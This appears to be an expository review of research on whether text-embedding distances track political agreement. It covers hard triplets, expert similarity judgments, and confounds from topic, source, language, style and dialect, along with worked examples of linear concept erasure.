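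On a bill that honoured AmeriCorps, a national service programme, the one-dimensional model mispredicted 31 of 408 votes, and the issue-adjusted model mispredicted one. A model with so many more parameters is bound to fit known votes better, but it also predicted held-out votes better in 12 years of records with about 1.2 million votes, which is stronger evidence. A single scale cannot order some legislators correctly on every issue. For example, Doc Hastings of Washington was more conservative overall than his fellow Republican Timothy Johnson of Illinois, but considerably more liberal on social issues.

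## What the distance between two opinions follows

Votes can test whether the distance between two embeddings reflects disagreement, just as they can test an estimated ideal point. If people who agree lie closer together than people who disagree, participants in an online deliberation should approve of statements near their own text more often than statements far from it. Blair and colleagues checked this on eight datasets of votes and found that approval rises with cosine similarity. They then built cases in which wording and stance conflict, and in most of them similarity depended on the wording rather than the stance.

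### The cosine margin in two parts

Suppose a participant has written a text a and prefers statement p to statement q. A ranking by cosine gets this right if the margin, cos(a, p) − cos(a, q), is positive. Blair and colleagues assume that, on any one topic, a small number of directions in the embedding space carry stance and values. Each vector then has one component along those directions, marked 1 below, and another at right angles to them, marked 2. For vectors of length one, the margin splits the same way:

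cos(a, p) − cos(a, q) = a₁ · (p₁ − q₁) + a₂ · (p₂ − q₂)

The term a₁ · (p₁ − q₁) is the preference part, and a₂ · (p₂ − q₂) is the nuisance part. In the invented example below, p supports the participant's position in new words, and q opposes it in nearly the participant's words.

| | Preference part | Nuisance part | Cosine with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement p | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Statement q | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
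| Margin | 0.16 | −0.18 | −0.02 |

The preference part of the similarity is 0.16 higher for p, but the nuisance part, which comes from shared wording, is 0.18 higher for q, so cosine wrongly ranks q first. If the nuisance part counted half as much, p would correctly rank first, by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. Retraining an encoder on such cases is meant to produce this kind of reweighting.

Even without any nuisance part, cosine would not quite measure preference. Blair and colleagues follow the standard voting model, in which approval falls as the squared distance between the person and the statement grows. Suppose stance lies along a single line, with a mild supporter of a policy and a mild statement both at 0.2 and a strident statement at 0.6. The distance between the person and the mild statement is zero, so that statement fits perfectly. The preference part of cosine instead multiplies the positions,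 which gives 0.04 for the mild statement and 0.12 for the strident one. The sign of the product shows whether the person and the statement are on the same side, but its size keeps growing as the statement becomes more extreme than the person.

The split defines two parts, but researchers can't compute them directly for a real pair of texts because nothing in an encoder marks the directions that carry stance. They have to infer how much each part matters from the rankings that cosine gets right and wrong.

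### Approval by similarity band

Blair and colleagues use 11 datasets, which cover 1,462 participants, 3,958 statements and about 1.46 million pairs of statements in which a participant preferred one to the other. Three are surveys, two on abortion and one on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, in which people wrote their opinions and then rated statements written by a language model. Three more come from the deliberation platform Remesh, where people voted on each other's answers about campus protests, foreign intervention and the right to assemble. The other five are Polis conversations on subjects including Brexit and Canadian electoral reform.

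The eight Remesh and Polis datasets record participants' votes on statements. The cosine similarity between each participant's own text and every statement they voted on was computed, and the pairs were sorted into fifths by similarity. With all four encoders tested, approval rose with each step from the least similar fifth to the most similar, where it was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points higher. If, hypothetically, people approved of half the statements in the least similar fifth, they would approve of 65 to 70 percent in the most similar and still reject about a third.

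These bands pool all the votes, and one conversation, from Bowling Green, accounts for 93 percent of the 1.46 million comparisons, so it may well dominate the pooled result. The surveys provide a separate check because people in them rated statements from 0 to 6. With the encoder Sentence-T5-XL, the rank correlation between cosine and rating was 0.44 and 0.42 in the abortion surveys and 0.25 in the chatbot survey.

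Blair and colleagues also tested whether clusters of embeddings are groups of people who agree, which is how some analysts interpret them. They averaged the embeddings of each Remesh participant's comments, divided the participants into 3 to 10 clusters, and compared how often people approved of comments from their own cluster and from the others. The difference averaged 5.6 percentage points and ranged from 1.4 to 9.7, depending on the topic and the number of clusters. Randomly shuffled clusters gave differences of at most half a point. The clusters therefore contain some information about agreement, but the difference is far too small to call them camps. The differences were smallest on the right to assemble, where people approved of most comments anyway, so there was little disagreement to find.

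A further measure, triplet accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the statement a participant preferred has the higher cosine similarity with the participant's own text. Guessing would give 50 percent. Sentence-T5-XL averaged 65.2 percent across the datasets, the best result among 25 existing encoders, 20 of which averaged between 55 and 61 percent. Its accuracy varied widely between datasets, with 81.1 percent on one of the abortion surveys and 55.5 percent on Canadian electoral reform. Four of the Polis conversations have fewer than 20 participants each but count as much as the others in the average, so a gap of one or two percentage points between encoders means little.

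No encoder could reach 100 percent accuracy, because people don't always write enough to reveal what they will approve of. Blair and colleagues retrained an encoder, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 913 errors that remained. It attributed a fifth of them to participants' texts that contained too little information. In Bowling Green, where comments are short, the share was 73 percent.

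### Hard triplets

People who share a stance often share vocabulary too, so the rise in approval could come from the part of the cosine that reflects stance or the part that reflects vocabulary. To separate the two, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' texts twice, once keeping the stance but changing the words, and once reversing the stance but keeping nearly all the words. The original and its two rewrites form a hard triplet, and an encoder passes if it places the original closer to the rewrite with the same stance.

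In one example, a participant wrote that something should be legal because "religion has no place in politics if we truly want to be free". The reversed version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The reworded version, which is meant to keep the stance, says that true freedom requires legislation to remain secular. With Sentence-T5-XL, the original has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the reversed version and 0.82 with the reworded one, so the participant's opinion is closer to an opponent's in the embedding space.

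The table compares triplet accuracy on votes, the "natural" triplets, with accuracy on 875 hard triplets. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder | Natural triplets | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 |

BGE-large, a widely used search encoder, placed the opposing statement closer in almost 94 percent of the hard triplets. Using it to find allies for a participant could therefore work much worse than choosing at random if the candidates included opponents who used the participant's own phrases. Such cases occur in real debates, for instance when two sides argue over one word in a proposed amendment or when people quote a slogan to reject it. But they are a small part of ordinary deliberation, so the same encoder can still do better than chance on votes.

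The right answers in the hard triplets also depend on GPT-4o having followed its instructions, since no participant voted on the rewrites. The example above shows how this can go wrong, because the reworded version keeps the participant's reason, secular legislation, but drops the conclusion that the practice should be legal. A person could want secular laws and still oppose legalisation on other grounds. Such doubtful cases could explain some of the failures, but they are very unlikely to fully explain a score of 6.3 percent.

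Some of the failures may also reflect a narrower weakness with negation, since inserting "not" is an easy way to reverse a stance. *NSFL* (2026) reports results on NevIR, a test in which two search queries differ by a single negation and each has its own correct document. BGE-large ranked the right document higher for 61.1 percent of individual queries, but for both queries in only 25.6 percent of pairs. It therefore put the same document first for both queries in about 71 percent of pairs, despite the negation. An encoder with this weakness will fail many hard triplets even if it separates opponents well when they make different arguments in different words.

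### Whether stance contributes on natural data

Blair and colleagues conclude from the drop in accuracy that the preference signal on natural data comes almost entirely from nuisance variation that happens to correlate with preference. The drop shows that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict, but it is also compatible with all of the preference signal on natural data coming from stance.

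Two imaginary encoders illustrate why. On natural triplets, the first has a preference part of 0.02 in favour of the right statement, and its nuisance part is noise that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08. It ranks 60 percent of these triplets correctly, entirely because of stance. On hard triplets, the shared wording pushes the average nuisance part down to −0.13, and accuracy falls to 8 percent. The second encoder has no preference part. People who agree tend to use similar words, so its nuisance part averages 0.02 on natural triplets, and it also gets 60 percent right. If its nuisance part averages −0.11 on hard triplets, its accuracy there is 8 percent too. The two encoders have identical scores, although only the first one's success on natural triplets comes from stance.

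Several other results suggest that stance has some effect on the distance. When GPT-4o applied the same rewriting instructions to a set of training texts, the reversed versions shared 70 percent of their combined vocabulary with the originals, and the reworded versions shared only 12 percent, so an encoder that responded only to shared words would get nearly every hard triplet wrong. Sentence-T5-XL gets 48.3 percent of them right. Something must therefore offset most of the pull of the shared words, and stance is an obvious candidate. A projection learned from votes also raises Sentence-T5-XL's accuracy on the hard triplets to 81.1 percent without changing the encoder, so its vectors must contain usable information about stance.

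A better test would hold the amount of rewording constant. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) does this in an audit of the similarity thresholds that software agents use. It points out that people usually reverse a statement with a small edit, such as adding "not", but restate it by composing a new sentence. A simple comparison of the two therefore also compares small edits with large ones. In that comparison, reversing a statement appeared to move its embedding less than restating it in all 180 cases, by a factor of between 2.6 and 10.3. The audit then tested both kinds of change at high and low word overlap with the original, and reversal moved the embedding more than restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons.

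This result concerns agents, not political opinions, but hard triplets have the same imbalance by design. One rewrite reverses the opinion with as few changes as possible, while the other keeps the opinion but changes the wording as much as possible. Hard triplets can therefore show that distance sometimes fails to follow stance, but they are a poor measure of how much stance affects distance in general. Blair and colleagues produced agreeing rewrites that keep most of the original's words, but used them for training. Testing unmodified encoders on triplets in which both rewrites stay close to the original would show whether distance follows stance when large differences in wording don't interfere.

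### Stance in the vectors of single words

Earlier evidence suggested that stance has a small effect on embeddings. In *One Word, Two Sides*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2022) asked whether a word such as "animal" gets a different vector when opponents of zoos use it than when supporters do. They used BERT, a language model, to compute context-dependent vectors for words in tweets and short arguments on 83 issues.

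For each issue, the researchers randomly split the sentences on each side into two halves. Within each half, they averaged the vectors of every occurrence of a word. They then compared halves by the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the words they shared. Halves from the same side were more alike than halves from opposite sides in 99 percent of 332 comparisons, which would not be expected if stance left no trace. When the researchers used only the ten words least specific to each issue, the figure was still 90 percent, though for tweets alone the result with these words was not statistically significant.

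The pattern is consistent, but the differences are small. The average cosine differed by 0.047 between a same-side and an opposite-side comparison, and by 0.013 even between two same-side comparisons. Garí Soler and colleagues could detect the effect because they averaged over many words and over about 14 sentences per word on each side. A single opinion has far less text to average, so differences in phrasing could easily hide the effect.

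The trace may also reflect subject matter more than stance. Supporters of zoos might use "animal" in sentences about breeding programmes, and opponents in sentences about cages. BERT's vectors for the word would differ because the surrounding words differ, even if they encoded nothing about which side a sentence takes. This hardly matters to a researcher who only wants to detect that two groups disagree, but it matters for measuring distance, because an opponent who discusses breeding programmes would be placed among the supporters.

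### Encoders compared with experts

Even if distance does not follow agreement, it might still follow how similar two opinions seem to people who know the subject. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* introduced the Stakeholder Grounding Exercise to test this. In each round, an expert receives 20 statements and arranges them on a flat canvas so that similar ones lie close together. The axes have no labels, so the experts decide for themselves what makes two statements similar. Two experts arrange each set independently.

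Six experts, five of them from a Danish think tank, each did 14 rounds with statements about responsible AI and about the future of welfare. The welfare statements came from local politicians. Another six, all doctoral students working on AI and society, did seven rounds with descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI.

The analysis takes one statement as an anchor and asks which of two others lies closer to it. If P is the share of such questions on which two arrangements agree, the score is

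α = 2P − 1

so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Experts often place two statements at nearly the same distance from the anchor, and the order then means little. The researchers therefore recalculated α while requiring the farther statement to be more and more clearly farther away, and averaged the results. They scored each of 32 encoders against the experts in the same way, as if it were another participant.

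The best encoder agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other, by 18.2 points on welfare, 26.9 points on responsible AI and 16.1 points on the federal uses. Each point is 0.01 of α, which corresponds to half a percentage point in how often two answers match. On responsible AI, the experts' α was about 0.65, which means they gave the same answer about 82 percent of the time. The best encoder agreed with an expert about 69 percent of the time, which is still well above chance.

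Where an expert's arrangement was most decisive, the best encoder usually matched it, but its errors followed a pattern. For example, one statement about responsible AI was that misinformation will make facts hard to check. An expert placed it close to a complaint that fabricated content is too easy to produce, and far from a worry that AI will reinforce old stereotypes. The encoder placed it closer to the worry about stereotypes. All three statements are about harm from AI, but the first two describe much the same problem, while the third describes a different problem with a different remedy.

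Counting shared characters or words doesn't explain the experts' arrangements either. A method that compares short sequences of characters came 23rd of 34 on both Danish datasets, ahead of ten of the neural encoders, several of which were built for English. A method that only checks which words two statements share came last on every dataset.

An expert can adapt to the 20 statements on the canvas, while an encoder gives each statement the same vector whichever other statements appear. To test whether this difference explains the encoders' weaker results, the researchers combined all the experts' arrangements into a single fixed map. The map scored between 13.5 and 29.9 points higher than the best encoder, so a fixed position for each statement can capture much more of the experts' judgment than current encoders do. However, the comparison favors the map because the researchers built it from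 the same judgments they scored it on.

The gap also mattered less for some uses than for others. The researchers divided each set of statements into clusters and scored how well the clusters matched, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. For the Danish statements, the experts' clusters matched each other at 0.33, and the best encoder's clusters matched the experts' at 0.27. For the federal uses, the experts matched each other at only 0.16, and several encoders matched the experts at least that well.

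These experts judged how similar the statements were, not whether the statements agreed. Two politicians may both name the cost of elderly care as the main threat to welfare but want opposite policies, and an expert could reasonably place their statements close together. The exercise therefore can't show whether the distance between embeddings reflects differences in stance. It does show that encoders differ from informed readers even on similarity of meaning, which is much closer to what developers train them to capture.

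### Newer encoders and written instructions

The four encoders in the hard-triplet test all date from before 2024, so newer ones might do better. Blair and colleagues tested three Voyage 4 models, released in January 2026, on natural triplets. The models scored between 59.3 and 60.5 percent, about the same as the much older e5-large-v2. On Brexit and Canadian electoral reform, the largest of the three scored 50.3 and 48.3 percent, no better than guessing, though both conversations are small.

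Instructions haven't solved the problem in the tests so far. Blair and colleagues instructed two encoders, GTE-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct and Stella, to retrieve statements with the same stance and underlying values. They scored 53.8 and 52.7 percent on natural triplets, the lowest scores of all 25. GTE-Qwen2 scored exactly the same with an ordinary web search instruction, and Stella scored 52.8 percent with a general similarity instruction. Both are fairly small models, and larger ones may follow instructions better. In the Stakeholder Grounding Exercise, ten variants of the instruction raised an encoder's α by at most 0.08.

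Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a larger and more recent model, often returned arguments from the wrong side of a claim. Sparacino and colleagues deleted the words of each query one at a time to see which ones affected its cosine similarity. The words of the claim accounted for about three quarters of the total change, and the instruction for only a quarter. A reranker, which reads the query and the argument together instead of comparing two finished vectors, reduced the share of wrong-sided arguments only from 39.7 to 38.5 percent. Compressing each text into one vector is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of these errors.

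A test outside politics had a similar result. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) examined more than 25 encoders on distinctions between concepts, and all of them did much worse when the wrong answer closely resembled the right one. The best, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, fell from 73.9 to 57.2 percent. The 8B version, with over ten times as many parameters, did no better.

Higher scores sometimes come from methods that use more than raw distance. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) gives Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Octen-Embedding-8B and other encoders an instruction to classify stance. It then compares each text with the average embedding of texts people have labelled as for or against. The labels supply the direction that separates the two sides, so a good result doesn't show that the instruction made distance reflect agreement. Sun and colleagues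 regard instructions as a promising step but warn that following them doesn't guarantee sensitivity to stance.

Blair and colleagues report no hard-triplet scores for the Voyage 4 models or the two instructed encoders, and their comparison does not include Qwen3-Embedding or Gemini Embedding 2. It is unsafe to assume that any of these models resembles BGE-large, because hard-triplet scores differ by as much as 42 points even among the four older encoders.

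## Topic, source, style, language and dialect in the vector

Besides shared wording, a text's subject, source, language, style and dialect contribute to the nuisance part of the cosine because they affect where an encoder places the text. If two groups differ in any of these, their texts can lie farther apart than their opinions warrant, and an analyst who reads distance as disagreement will overstate how much the groups disagree.

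### Topic

Topic strongly affects the vector because contrastive training mostly separates texts by subject. Even when researchers compare only articles on the same topic, the articles can describe different events. He, Mokhberian and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Detecting Polarized Topics Using Partisanship-aware Contextualized Topic Embeddings*, when they measured how much American news outlets disagreed about aspects of the COVID-19 pandemic.

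They collected 66,368 articles from three liberal and three conservative outlets, ran a topic model on them and kept 30 topics. They also trained BERT further to tell liberal articles from conservative ones. For each outlet and topic, they took the ten most relevant articles and averaged BERT's vectors for the topic's keywords. The polarisation score for two outlets on a topic is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between their averages, so it is 0 if the averages point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

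Court rulings were one of the three highest-scoring topics for the Huffington Post and Breitbart. When the researchers read the articles, they found no clear disagreement, because the two outlets had covered different cases. But the score was too low for the Black Lives Matter protests, on which human readers found the outlets far apart. One outlet wrote about justice and the other about riots, but both often mentioned protests and violence.

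The choice of vector mattered even more. Before the extra training, every topic scored below 0.1 for every pair of outlets, which would suggest near-total agreement. After the training, every topic scored above 0.98 in the three pairs tested with whole-article vectors. Only the keyword vectors gave scores spread across the range. On ten topics that people had labelled, these scores identified an average of 52 percent of the three most polarised topics across nine pairs of outlets. Choosing three topics at random would identify 30 percent, and a method based on word counts identified 26 percent.

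### Source and language

Developers often fill a training batch with texts from a single collection. The encoder then learns to tell one tweet from another, but gets little training in placing a tweet about immigration near a bill about immigration. Encoders similarly separate texts by language, because even when their training includes translations, it also includes large amounts of text in one language at a time. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) offer this explanation in *The Medium Is Not the Message* and measure the consequences with ten encoders.

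In one test, they pooled 3,211 newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders. Each text was labeled with one of 21 policy areas, such as education. They sorted the embeddings into 21 clusters and calculated purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common policy area in their cluster. Purity was between 0.21 and 0.33, depending on the encoder. After they removed information about the source from the vectors, purity rose for every encoder, to between 0.30 and 0.48.

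Language had a larger effect. For Swiss court decisions with summaries in both German and Italian, the researchers searched for the text nearest to each summary. With multilingual E5-large, the nearest text was the same decision's summary in the other language only 17.5 percent of the time, but 82.6 percent after they removed language information from the embeddings. MiniLM, a small English encoder, rose only from 0.3 to 2.3 percent, since removing language information doesn't help much when an encoder can't represent what the German text means.

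The first principal component of the German and French summaries separated the two languages almost perfectly. A public consultation held in both languages could therefore produce two clusters that look like opposing camps, even if German and French speakers held the same mix of opinions. Pooling posts from a platform popular with the left and letters to a newspaper read by the right could have the same effect. Those clusters would even correlate with political views, although the encoder had only separated posts from letters.

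### Linear concept erasure

Fan and colleagues removed source and language information by linear concept erasure, which changes the vectors so that no linear model can use them to predict a chosen label. For a label with two values, this requires the two groups to have the same average vector. Of the many transformations that achieve this, Fan and colleagues used the one from *LEACE* (2023), which minimizes the average squared distance between the original and changed vectors.

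For two groups, the formula is

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the average of all the vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

An invented example has two tweets and two bills. One text of each kind is about immigration and the other is about health.

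| Text | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet on immigration | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Tweet on health | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| Bill on immigration | (0, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Bill on health | (−2, −2) | (−1, 0) |

Before erasure, the tweet on immigration is 2 away from the tweet on health and about 4.5 from the bill on immigration, so a clustering program would group the texts by source.

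1. Average each group. The tweets average (1, 2) and the bills average (−1, −2), so δ is (2, 4) and μ is (0, 0).
2. Calculate the covariances. The first coordinate has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 2.
3. Score how much each text resembles a tweet, which is the upper bracket in the formula. Here the score equals the second coordinate, so it is 2 for both tweets and −2 for both bills. The first coordinate gets no weight, because it also varies with topic and the second already identifies the source.
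4. Divide the score by the lower bracket, which is 4, multiply by δ, and subtract the result. Each tweet moves by (−1, −2) and each bill by (1, 2).

After erasure, the two texts on immigration are at the same point, and so are the two on health. The distance between the topics is still 2. A simpler method would drop a perpendicular from each point onto the line at right angles to δ. That would also give the two sources the same average, but it would move the texts slightly farther and shrink the distance between topics to 1.8. The two methods give the same result when every coordinate has a variance of 1 and none are correlated. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that in this case a common way of steering generative models is the same as LEACE.

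The analyst needs labels to fit the formula but can then apply it to texts without labels. Fan and colleagues fitted it on policy texts or legal summaries and applied it unchanged to other legal and news collections, where search and similarity scores stayed about the same. The formula didn't help with English news articles from dozens of outlets with only a handful of articles each, presumably because so few articles give a poor estimate of an outlet's average.

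All these tests measure whether texts on the same policy area or event end up closer together. They don't show that texts by people who agree also end up closer together, so erasing source may leave an encoder that sorts opinions very cleanly by subject.

### Erasure without labels

Analysts often don't know where a text came from, because people lose these details when they merge and repackage collections. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tested whether analysts can use the embeddings alone to find what to remove. The simplest method deletes the first principal component. Another clusters the embeddings and gives LEACE the cluster numbers in place of labels.

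Before any erasure, a linear model could identify the source or language of a text almost perfectly in all six collections studied with the encoder E5-small. On Swiss court summaries in German, French and Italian, the clusters matched the languages so well that erasure with cluster labels worked as well as erasure with the true labels. Erasure raised the share of summaries with their counterpart among the ten nearest texts from 49 to 97 percent. The researchers fitted each method on some documents and tested it on others, so their results also support the earlier ones of Fan and colleagues, who fitted and tested on the same texts.

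Removal failed mainly because it deleted too few directions or the wrong thing. The average embeddings of three languages normally differ along two directions, so deleting one principal component raised retrieval only to 90 percent, while deleting two raised it to 97 percent. Removal targeted the wrong thing in MiniLM embeddings of US Supreme Court case summaries from two sources, where the clustering program found two clusters almost unrelated to the sources. Deleting more directions doesn't reliably help, because it eventually removes useful content too. On the policy texts, a method that deleted up to 32 directions left less information about the source than the clustering method did, but it also gave less pure clusters (0.26 against 0.32).

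The second failure could be much worse for opinions. In these collections, language or source was often the most prominent division. If comments were all in one language, from one website and about one proposal, the most prominent division might be between supporters and opponents. A method without labels would then remove their disagreement as nuisance variation. Kiepura and colleagues didn't examine cases where the nuisance correlates with the content of interest.

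Erasure also leaves some information behind even with correct labels. If one group's texts lie at −1 and 1 and another's all lie at 0, the averages are equal but the groups are still distinguishable. After Kiepura and colleagues used the true labels to erase language from the three-language Swiss summaries, a linear model scored 0.58 at identifying the language, where chance is 0.5, but a small neural network still scored 0.92. Clusters and nearest neighbours depend on the whole arrangement of the points, so language can still affect them when the averages are equal.

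### Style

An encoder represents what a text says and how it says it in the same vector, so a formal and an informal version of one opinion get different vectors. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) measured this difference with a small encoder, F2LLM-v2-80M. Rewrites of the same text in various styles had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with each other. But style rarely outweighed content, since a text was closer to a restyled version of itself than to a different text more than 99 percent of the time.

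The result was very different when the competing text changed only one fact. For 8,327 passages, a language model wrote a faithful rewrite in another style and a near-copy with a single error, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. The average cosine with the original was 0.83 for the rewrites and 0.99 for the near-copies. The encoder placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite was in 99.6 percent of cases. Part of this gap comes from length, since the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals and the gap grew with the length of the rewrite. Hard triplets have much the same design, except that the competing text reverses the stance instead of changing a fact.

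Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, separated style from topic using two works of French literature. In *Exercices de style*, Raymond Queneau tells one story about a bus journey in many styles. Félix Fénéon's very short news items cover many subjects in one style. The researchers had GPT-4o retell the bus stories in Fénéon's style and the news items in Queneau's styles, which gave four groups of 73 texts in each language. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and sorted them into four clusters. With the best encoders, the clusters matched the groups fairly well, scoring up to 0.85 in French and 0.78 in English, where 1 is perfect. Since two of the groups tell the same story, topic alone can't explain the match. But the English instructions for retelling the bus story also set a 30-word limit, so length may explain some of the separation.

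Changes in style and form also affect how well encoders perform. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* by Frank and Afli (2026) used a language model to paraphrase texts, switch them between formal and informal language, change their length or translate them. On English data, the scores of 11 encoders fell by 8.4 points on average, and by 4.6 points without the translations. People who compared the originals with the rewrites generally judged that the meaning had survived. Their ratings were only weakly related to how far the embeddings had moved, so poor rewriting probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

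If organisations answer a consultation in formal prose and residents answer in casual posts, these shifts could make the two groups look opposed when they want the same thing. Removing style first would require a way to measure it, and ordinary encoders aren't suited to that. In *STEB*, a benchmark of style tasks by Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 34.7 and the best specialised encoder scored 50.8. Ordinary embeddings still contain a good deal of stylistic information. When a linear model sorted texts into five equally common levels of a grammatical or surface feature, it was right 43 to 49 percent of the time with three ordinary encoders, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

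Differences in topic can also look like differences in style. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) compares encoders on 319 posts by 30 students. MiniLM, an encoder trained to capture meaning, seemed to tell the students apart rather well. The paper attributes this to subject matter, since each student's posts usually come from a single course.

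Researchers who want vectors of style alone have to break this link during training. Treating two texts by one author as a matching pair isn't enough, because many authors return to the same subjects. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) controls for this. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), its training data came from 100 Reddit communities, and it used a post's conversation or community as a stand-in for topic. When the text by a different author comes from the same conversation as the text to be matched, the model can't use subject matter to pick out the right author. *StyleDistance* (2024) instead uses a language model to write the same content in different styles.

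An analyst could in principle give LEACE such a style vector in place of a label. But LEACE removes a whole direction however weakly it correlates with the style vector, which may have hundreds of coordinates. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes a case in which the vector to be erased has as many coordinates as the embedding, and small correlations are enough to reduce every embedding to zero.

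### Dialect

Unlike style, dialect often marks a social group, so it affects the vector in the same way for many people. African American English is the dialect researchers have studied most in this context. According to *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), millions of people across the United States speak it, though not all African Americans do and not all of its speakers are African American. The paper warned that software for analysing social media might misjudge the opinions of people who speak the dialect.

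Few studies have tested text embeddings directly. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) did so with the encoder EmbeddingGemma and tweets in African American English that people had rewritten in standard American English. The table shows the average cosine similarity between each standard version and several alternatives.

| Compared with the standard version | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Tweet with some letters swapped | 0.96 |
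| Original tweet in African American English | 0.92 |
| Tweet with some letters deleted | 0.84 |
| Translations into six languages | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| Unrelated texts | 0.41 |

Dialect therefore moved the vector about a seventh as far as a complete change of subject, measured by the drop in cosine. Rule-based conversion of standard English into five dialects left the cosine above 0.98. The larger shift in the tweets may be closer to the effect of real speakers' dialect, though a person who rewrites a tweet can also change its tone or emphasis.

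Whether 0.92 is high enough depends on how much a text's EmbeddingGemma vector changes when its stance does, which Yang did not test. If an opinion and its opposite, both in standard English, had a cosine of 0.95, the opinion would be closer to its opposite than to the same opinion in the other dialect. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on matched political opinions.

Even a small shift can matter if it always goes in the same direction. Two results suggest that dialect shifts vectors this way, although neither concerns embeddings of whole opinions. Yang trained a linear model to tell the two dialects apart from the internal vectors of nine language models as they worked on reasoning problems, and it was right at least 99 percent of the time. An earlier project, *VALUE* (2022), built a dialect axis for single words by averaging the differences between vectors of matched words, then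 used it to find further pairs, such as "the" and "da".

A consistent shift has its greatest effect when analysts compare group averages. Suppose dialect moves texts by 0.2 along a direction in which individual texts vary with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is barely noticeable between two texts, but the average of 400 texts has a standard error of 0.05, so the shift clearly separates two groups of that size. Averaging shrinks the differences between individuals but keeps the difference in dialect, which an analyst could report as a difference in opinion.

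Other evidence comes from language models that label text, which is a different task from embedding it. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models labeled the sentiment of posts in African American English and standard English. Translation errors could explain some of the differences between the two versions' labels, so the analysis also translated the posts back and kept only those whose two African American English versions received the same label. For 13 to 48 percent of these posts, depending on the model, the standard version received a different label. If dialect affects how a model labels sentiment, it could easily affect how the model labels stance too.

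*Lost in the Request* (2026) found that email agents performed worse on three benchmarks when requests were in non-standard varieties of English. The requests contained as many dialect features as possible, so this was a deliberate worst case. The agents still performed worse when they already had the right email, so poor search can't be the only cause.

### When dialect and values go together

Erasing dialect would be a reasonable remedy if speakers of each dialect held the same mix of views. If they don't, erasing it also removes part of the difference in their values. Suppose 50 people write about a proposal in a regional dialect and 50 write about it in the standard language. Of the dialect writers, 40 support the proposal and 10 oppose it. Of the standard-language writers, 10 support it and 40 oppose it. An ideal encoder gives each text two coordinates, the first for stance and the second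 for dialect.

| Writers | Number | Before erasure | After erasing dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect, support | 40 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Dialect, oppose | 10 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Standard, support | 10 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Standard, oppose | 40 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

The dialect writers average (0.6, 1) and the standard writers (−0.6, −1), so the direction that LEACE removes contains stance as well as dialect. The formula turns a text at (s, g) into (s − 0.6g, 0). Both groups now average zero, so the real difference of 1.2 in their average stance is gone, along with 36 percent of the variance in stance.

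Erasure also makes distance a worse guide to whether two individual writers agree. Before erasure, a dialect writer who supports the proposal is 2.0 away from a standard writer who supports it and 2.8 away from one who opposes it. After erasure, the distances are 1.2 and 0.8, so the opponent is closer. If half of each group had supported the proposal, LEACE would have removed only the dialect coordinate and left stance intact.

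He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no better choice of linear eraser can avoid this conflict. Whenever two labels such as stance and dialect are associated, three things cannot all hold for the erased vectors:

1. Dialect groups have the same average overall.
2. Dialect groups have the same average among supporters, and also among opponents.
3. Supporters and opponents have different averages.

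The example satisfies the first and third but fails the second, because supporters are at 0.4 in one dialect and 1.6 in the other. He, Li and colleagues also show, under simplifying assumptions, that the separation between the two majorities shrinks in proportion to the association. In the example, the share of supporters differs by 0.6 between the groups, and the distance in stance between dialect supporters and standard opponents falls by 60 percent, from 2 to 0.8.

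*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds the requirement that the covariance between the vectors and a label of interest stay the same. With stance as that label, the method would move the four positions in the example farther apart but keep them in the same order, and the dialect supporter would still be closer to the standard opponent than to the standard supporter.

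He, Li and colleagues give up the first condition instead. Their eraser removes only the differences between dialect groups that remain when stance is held fixed. In the example, it would move every supporter to (1, 0.6) and every opponent to (−1, −0.6), whichever dialect they write in. The groups' average stance would still differ by 1.2, as it should, because the groups do disagree. They tested the eraser only on images. On chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear model lost under ordinary LEACE.

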